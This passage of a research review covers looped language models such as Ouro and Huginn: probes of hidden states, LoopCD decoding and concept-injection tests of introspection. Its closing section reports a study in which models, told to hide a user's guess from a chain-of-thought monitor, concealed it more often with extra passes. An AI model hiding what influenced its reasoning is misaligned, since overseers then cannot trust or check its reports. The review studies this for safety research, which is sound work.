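| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, second logic set | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

The last two intervals include 50%, so these replications neither confirm the effect nor rule it out. On GSM8K, about 95% of the model's answers were right, which left few wrong ones to compare. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking gave a final answer within the length limit only 47% of the time.

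The states may also reveal little that isn't in the text. A simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the 73 pairs, about the same as the probe. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same text, did about as well on this set. On the first set, DeBERTa matched the probe under the original labels but fell to 0.523 when Kirin judged each response by its first answer.

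The signal seems to come partly from how early an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78% of the pairs from the second set, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of these pairs but in only 52% of the others. So an observer can get an early warning that an answer will be wrong, but this isn't evidence that the states contain a hidden judgement found nowhere else.

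### When the signal appears

Kirin used a different task to find out when information about the quality of an answer becomes readable. The model read several finished answers to the same question, and a probe compared each pair, A and B, with the score

s(A, B) = w · (h_A − h_B)

Swapping the answers only reverses the sign, so their order can't bias the probe. The data contained 8,592 answers on logic, maths, coding and other subjects, some made by deliberately corrupting correct answers.

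At layer 8, the probe's top choice was among the best answers in 40% of groups after the first pass, 56% after the second and 63% after the third. Chance was 28%, and ranking the answers by length did worse than that. Probes trained on shuffled labels, which should perform at chance, scored 33% to 42% for reasons Kirin couldn't find. The layer-8 probe beat its own shuffled control by only 6 percentage points on the first pass but by 19 on the fourth, so the signal is weak at first and clearly grows.

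The same pattern appeared in three other Ouro models. In Huginn, accuracy rose from 33% to 44% over eight passes.

Probes transferred better from the fourth pass to the first than from the first to the fourth. A probe trained on the first pass was 11 to 21 points less accurate on the fourth pass than one trained there, which seems to suggest that the passes store this information differently. But a probe trained on the fourth pass was about as accurate on the first pass as one trained there at layers 16 and 24, and 4.5 points less accurate at layer 8.

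A likely explanation is that both passes use nearly the same direction, but the signal is weaker on the first. Suppose a good answer moves the state 1 unit along some direction on the first pass and 5 units on the fourth, with equal noise. A probe trained on the first pass would estimate that direction poorly, but one trained on the fourth would estimate it well and could then be applied to the first.

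This need not conflict with Wang and Reid's finding that "Italy" disappears when an averaged linear map carries it from one Ouro pass to the next. Their test followed a representation through the conversion between passes, while Kirin compared the same layer in different passes. Because the weights are tied, layer 8 can use the same format in each pass, even if the state changes format in between. Wang and Reid found a similar repetition in their lenses. In Huginn, the lenses for passes 8 and 12 were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991.

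Such probes also work on ordinary transformers. On a larger version of the data, a probe on MiniCPM, a 40-layer model without a loop, picked a best answer in 54% of groups, compared with 63% for Ouro-RLTT. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to looping. Looping does let an observer track how the signal develops at the same layer across passes.

### Reading a signal and using it

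If the model were using the signal that a probe reads, changing that signal might change its answers. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction and adding it to the states, and none consistently improved accuracy. Other interventions failed as well:

- Giving extra passes to the questions that a probe marked as hard worked no better than assigning them at random.
- Disturbing the state partway through and letting the model continue found correct answers less often than ordinary sampling did, though this test covered only four tasks.
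- A small trained adapter, meant to link one direction to correct answers, changed accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0.

These experiments were small, and the steering directions came from older probes rather than the one that read the first 48 tokens, so they don't show that the signal is useless to the model. But a probe can detect a symptom of failure without identifying its cause. If it detects that the model is concluding too early, pushing the state along the probe's direction won't necessarily repair the reasoning.

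The probes were more useful for judging finished answers. When Kirin kept only the 70% of answers that the probes ranked highest, 92.6% of those were right, compared with 88.4% when the ranking used only surface features such as length and token confidence. The states had no clear advantage for choosing among four finished answers. On 39 questions with both right and wrong samples, the probe picked a right answer 34 times, and a selector that used only features such as length and completeness did so 35 times.

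*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) reports better results with Huginn, using a classifier that reads the states from successive passes and predicts whether the answer is right. The classifier reached an AUROC close to 1.0 on simple maths problems and about 0.8 on Python tasks. It improved as it received states from more passes, then plateaued. Using it to choose among sampled runs significantly improved the answers.

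This doesn't contradict Kirin's failed steering, because selecting a run doesn't change how the model computes. Du and colleagues' classifier takes states from every token of the answer as input, so it may use information that is also available from the text. Its score compares answers to different problems, so question difficulty could account for part of it.

### Using the predictions that decoding discards

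Ordinary decoding uses only the last pass's prediction. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, a paper from Apple, found a use for the first pass's prediction as well. Their method, LoopCD, compares the two and pushes the result further in the direction in which the prediction has moved:

z′ = z_R + ω(z_R − z_1)

Here z_1 and z_R are the scores for every possible next token after the first and last pass, and ω sets how much of the change between them is added to z_R. Suppose token A scores 2.0 after the first pass and 2.1 after the last, while token B rises from 1.0 to 2.0. Ordinary decoding ranks A higher. With ω = 0.5, A gets 2.1 + 0.05 = 2.15 and B gets 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, so B ranks higher because its score rose more between the two passes.

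An adaptive version reduces ω when the model is confident. Another version combines the states before the output layers instead of combining the scores, which adds almost no computation. No version requires further training. The table shows some of the largest gains and some of the losses, in percent correct.

| Model | Benchmark | Version | Ordinary decoding | LoopCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Adaptive scores | 61.88 | 73.33 |
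| Huginn | HumanEval (programming) | States | 22.56 | 31.71 |
| Ouro-2.6B | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Adaptive scores | 66.21 | 69.71 |
| Ouro-1.4B | WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | Adaptive scores | 70.80 | 68.35 |
| Parcae, 1.3 billion parameters | PIQA (physical common sense) | Adaptive scores | 72.03 | 70.35 |
| Huginn | MBPP (programming) | Adaptive scores | 42.06 | 41.27 |

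AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is three or four more correct answers per attempt at the whole set. Combining scores raised the average over seven multiple-choice benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.6 points. In six settings, models using LoopCD with half their usual passes did at least as well as with all their passes and no LoopCD, and used 22.5% to 48.2% less computation.

The first pass helps mainly because its errors are informative. Its predictions were 4.0 to 23.7 points less accurate on the multiple-choice benchmarks, and moving the result towards them always made it worse. In one test of Huginn on ARC-Challenge, comparing with the first pass gained 3.07 points, while comparing with the sixteenth, when the prediction had nearly settled, gained only 0.17. The gains came almost entirely from questions on which the model was undecided.

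In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) independently developed a similar method with the same name. They found that for about 10% to 15% of tokens, Huginn became confident too early and then revised its prediction. These tokens were often numbers, arithmetic signs or words such as "So" that start a new step. Their method raised Huginn's GSM8K accuracy from 33.2% to 36.6%. In a separate comparison, applying it only to these unstable tokens gained 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for applying it to all tokens. For Huginn, the eighth pass worked better as a reference than the fourth or the twelfth.

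Both methods show that earlier passes contain information that ordinary decoding doesn't use and that could improve the answer. The useful information is the difference between an early prediction and the final one, which the software can compute because it has saved both. The model could make this comparison itself only if its later state preserved enough of the earlier prediction.

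## Can a looped model report what happened in its earlier passes?

No published experiment has shown a looped model reliably reporting what happened in an earlier pass. In the most direct test, researchers inserted concepts into Ouro's state, and the model named them mainly when they were inserted in the last pass. Insertions that late may simply have pushed the output towards the right word. Ordinary transformers can sometimes detect such insertions, even ones made earlier in a conversation, but not reliably.

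### Concept injection

To check a model's report about its own state, researchers have to know what the state contained. With concept injection, they put the content there themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models this way. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the residual stream just before the model answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for the same request with other words:

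v_bread = h(bread) − mean of h(other words)

The injection adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h ← h + αv_bread

Here α is the injection strength. The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

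A second language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because an injected vector also makes the model more likely to write the word "bread", and the model could then infer the injection from its own text.

Some models report an injection when there is none, so Lindsey subtracted the false alarm rate from the success rate to get a net score. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network, and Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 trials. Models trained only on text prediction had many false alarms, and none had a net score above zero.

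An injection might make the model say yes to any question, and subtracting false alarms doesn't rule this out. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. The model might also say yes because doing so lets it talk about the injected concept. Another version of the prompt let Opus 4.1 talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the model still succeeded in 18% of trials.

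Lindsey also sets a stricter standard, which requires the model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state. If an injection makes "love" the most likely next word, a model asked what it is thinking about may answer "love" without representing that fact. If the model is instead asked whether it has an unexpected thought, it needs an additional step, because "love" doesn't answer the question. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and doesn't claim to have found the representation itself.

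Lindsey also tested access to an earlier state more directly, by putting the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense and then asking whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector at tokens before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. The text was the same in both cases, so the answer depended on the model's earlier activations, which it could read through the key-value cache.

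### Noticing an injection without knowing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". If the model could partly read the injected content, its wrong names should have been related to the injected concept, such as "sea" for "ocean".

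Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct naming to the injected vector pushing the output towards that word. Naming became much less accurate when they stopped the injection at the end of the question, which supports this explanation.

Their control questions cast some doubt even on plain detection. At one setting, the injected Qwen model said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have an injected thought more often than it said yes to either question. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

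Two other studies use stricter controls. *Introspection or entropy?* describes a test that injects one concept, such as "oceans", into open models and asks about another, such as "masquerades". The models answered yes about equally often whether or not the question named the injected concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) compares changes to the activations with matched changes to the input text. Models that passed the usual test couldn't reliably tell the two apart, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general.

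Part of the mechanism is known for the 62-layer model Gemma3-27B. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a set of late features pushes the model to answer "no" by default. Injected vectors activate other features in the layers after the injection, and these suppress the default. Naming the concept depends mostly on different, later layers.

The ability to detect injections also depends on training. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In checkpoints of another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared only after preference training, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. After fine-tuning on example answers alone, the model gave many false alarms and could not tell the two cases apart.

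The models had more ability than they showed. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, without increasing false alarms. A low score from a model that hasn't been trained for the task is therefore weak evidence of what the architecture allows.

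### Injections into an earlier message

In most of these experiments, the injection is still active while the model answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) turned it off first. They injected a concept vector into the middle third of the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that isn't looped, while it processed the opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, kept the key-value cache and asked the model about an injection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so any information about it had to come from the cached keys and values.

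With a plain prompt, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document explaining how a transformer can read its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

Much of the signal was missing from the output. With the logit lens, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including training that discourages claims about inner states, but did not test them.

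They also asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled each time. A vector that makes the word "death" more likely doesn't directly favour the digit next to it. With the best prompt, the answers contained 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model almost always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread".

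Answers to clear-cut control questions hardly shifted, but answers to questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. The prompt also had opposite effects in different models. The explanatory document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that the model can report an intervention on its earlier states, but not that it monitors its own thinking.

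An ordinary transformer can already report an injection by using its states at earlier tokens. A looped model would have to go beyond this baseline, such as by reporting a state from an earlier pass at the same token.

### Loop as a Bridge: verdicts and probes

A probe on a model's states can often judge an answer more accurately than the model itself does when asked. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) suspected that extra passes would let a looped model make better use of its own representations and close this gap. In *Loop as a Bridge*, they looked for this advantage in the Ouro models and their reasoning variants.

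They ran the models with one to eight passes on two tasks: judging whether an answer to a question was safe, and judging whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. For each task, they trained linear probes on the states at 80% of the stack's depth, using 16,000 labelled answers. They tested on 2,000 answers for safety and 4,000 for maths, half of them good and half bad.

With more passes, the model's own verdicts generally became more accurate, and the gap between their accuracy and that of the probes narrowed. Part of the narrowing came from the probes slowly becoming less accurate. With invented numbers, if verdicts improve from 60% to 66% while the probe falls from 80% to 76%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, and four points of that reduction come from the probe getting worse.

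The decline doesn't prove that the states lost information. Chen and colleagues point out that the best possible probe would be at least as accurate as the model's verdict, because it could copy the computation that produces the verdict from the final state. Their probes were linear and read one layer, so the information may only have become harder for such probes to read. On a different task, Kirin's probes improved between the first pass and the fourth.

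The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled answers, while the model had only a prompt. The model was judging text from other sources, such as maths solutions written by a much larger Qwen model. The experiment therefore shows how well Ouro's output reflects what its states contain about a text, not how well it can report what an earlier pass did.

### Loop as a Bridge: injecting a concept at each pass

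The other experiment in *Loop as a Bridge* adapts Lindsey's test to a looped model's passes. Chen and colleagues made vectors for 50 concepts by subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts from each concept's state, again at 80% of the stack's depth. They extracted and injected the vectors at every pass, in runs of one to eight passes, with 64 trials per concept. Qwen3-235B judged whether the model claimed to detect an injection and whether it named the concept. The researchers subtracted the rate at which the model claimed to detect an injection when there was none from the detection score.

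Detection tended to improve as the number of passes increased, and injections close to the last pass were easier to detect. Naming improved only when the injection came in the last pass itself. The runs had different lengths, so pass 2 was the last pass in some and an early one in others. Detection and naming therefore seem to depend on how many passes follow the injection rather than on the injected pass's number.

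Chen and colleagues had hoped to find "continuous introspection", in which later passes make an earlier representation easier to recognise. They found no sign of it, but they describe the study as preliminary and warn against treating the result as a flaw of looped models in general. All four models belong to one family, and another language model did the scoring. Ouro was trained with four passes, so half of the run lengths exceed what it was trained on.

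### Wang and Reid's injection test

In September 2026, Wang and Reid tested more architectures. They injected concepts into Ouro-2.6B, Huginn and an ordinary 64-layer model, Qwen3.6-27B, and asked each model to name what it was thinking of. They injected each concept only at the tokens of the user's instruction and measured its rank among all possible next tokens at the end of the prompt, so the concept had to reach the answer through attention.

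At the highest strength, the injected concept became Ouro's top prediction in 31% of cases. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100, and Qwen's best result was rank 173. The ranks for "lightning" show how differently the models responded:

| Model | No injection | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B | 7,524 | 622 | 31 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10,533 | 533 | 218 | 189 |
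| Huginn | 15,969 | 3,935 | 3,422 | 3,151 |

Huginn can put some of its states into words. When Wang and Reid replaced a concept that Huginn had already computed and was about to output, the replacement appeared among its top five predictions in 124 of 126 cases. Only concepts unrelated to its current computation failed to reach the output.

Wang and Reid note that Ouro is the only one of the three models whose training scored a prediction after every pass, and suggest this makes new content easier to put into words. That fits the results, but Ouro also differs from Huginn in its input injection, size and training data, and comparing one model of each kind can't show which difference is responsible.

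The test measures only whether Ouro names the concept. The vector could produce the answer "lightning" just by making that word more likely, so the 31% result doesn't show that Ouro detected an intervention. It also doesn't show access to early passes specifically, because Wang and Reid's method for Ouro covers passes 2 to 4, and pass 4 is the last.

### Why the last pass matters

Several explanations could account for Ouro's poor reports of early injections, and more than one may be right.

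**Later passes may undo the change.** Wang and Reid saw this when they replaced a concept that Ouro needed for an answer, such as a country in a question about its capital. Replacing the concept in passes 2, 3 and 4 changed the answer as intended in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for pass 2 alone. When replacing it only in pass 2 failed, the intended answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that pass, then fell to rank 44 by the end of pass 4, while the original answer returned to rank 1.

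Later passes can't undo every change. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept direction in pass 2, Ouro still got all 42 test questions right, but it got only six right when they removed ten directions. A concept vector changes the state along one direction, so it resembles the change that Ouro repaired.

Ouro's conversion between passes is a more likely cause of losing an early injection than forgetting at a fixed point, since the conversion may leave out a concept that the next word doesn't need. Ouro drifts instead of settling, and without convergence, path independence gives no reason to expect that an early injection will disappear.

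**Ouro was not trained to report injections.** Its reasoning variants received supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training that left OLMo unable to tell real injections from false alarms. This could explain low detection overall, but it doesn't readily explain why detection depends on the pass, unless late injections are easier to report for some other reason.

**The models are small.** The ordinary models that detected injections had at least 27 billion parameters, ten times as many as the larger Ouro. Size may well limit detection, but it doesn't explain the difference between passes either. It also isn't decisive for naming, since Ouro did far better at that than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in Wang and Reid's test.

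**A late injection may act directly on the output.** The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro has 48 layers, so an injection at 80% of the stack's depth in the last pass has about ten layers left before the output head. If the model runs four passes, an injection at the same depth has about 58 layers left in pass 3 and about 154 in pass 1. Lindsey found that injections in very late layers sometimes made Claude mention a concept without noticing an injection, or notice it only after writing the word.

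This explanation fits the naming results especially well. Across all 192 layer applications, the injection in pass 3 comes 70% of the way through the computation, close to Lindsey's best position in Claude, and the injection in pass 4 comes at 95%. If Ouro recognised injections as Claude does, one might expect pass 3 to work best, but naming improved only in the last pass.

The best explanation for the pattern is that the injection acts directly on the output and its signal is also lost in later passes. The detection scores are harder to interpret. Subtracting the false alarms from runs without an injection doesn't correct for any tendency to say yes that the injection itself causes. Checking for this tendency in Ouro would require the control questions that revealed it in Qwen3-235B.

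### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would run Ouro with its usual four passes and first train it to report injections. The training could use preference pairs or a single added vector, as in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, with examples spread evenly over all four passes. Researchers would then test the model on new concepts.

To test this, researchers would inject a concept into an earlier message during only one pass and stop the injection before the question, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. The model would answer with a number from a shuffled list that includes "no injection", so making the word "bread" more likely would not by itself produce the right answer. The researchers would also train a decoder to recover the concept from the states of every later pass.

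The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Can a decoder find a pass-2 concept in pass 4? | Reports after training |
|---|---|---|
| Later passes remove the concept | No | Good only for late injections |
| Ouro lacked training to report | Yes | Good for early and late injections |
| Ouro is too small | Yes | Poor in Ouro, better in a larger looped model |
| Late injections act directly on the output | Either | The advantage of the last pass shrinks, because the injection has stopped |

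The cache makes the second column harder to interpret. A concept injected during pass 2 at an earlier token could reach the question through passes 3 and 4 at that token, but pass 2 at the question can also read it directly from the pass-2 cache. To rule out this direct route, researchers could replace the cached pass-2 keys and values with those from a run without an injection. If the reports stayed accurate, the information must have carried over from one pass to the next.

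The controls would include unrelated questions, questions about the wrong concept, and trials in which the concept appears in the text instead of the activations. Researchers could also inject two concepts in different passes and ask which came first. They would have to vary the injection strengths independently of the order, since otherwise the model could pick the weaker trace. A correct answer would then require information about when each injection happened, which none of the tests so far have measured.

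### Written reasoning with more passes

Extra passes could also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) tested this by running Ouro's reasoning models with four, six and eight passes. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer as the user's guess, and another model checked whether the written reasoning revealed that the guess had influenced the result. When the prompt told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to hide this influence, its score for revealing it fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other tasks showed no consistent decline. In one logic problem, the larger model's reasoning referred to the guess 22 times with four passes, six times with six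 and never with eight. Changes in accuracy or reasoning length did not explain the declines, though six and eight passes are more than Ouro had in training. Looping alone doesn't seem to make reasoning less informative. Under the same instruction to hide the influence, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses two passes, averaged 78.75%, while six ordinary models of similar size or depth averaged between 66.22% and 79.25%.
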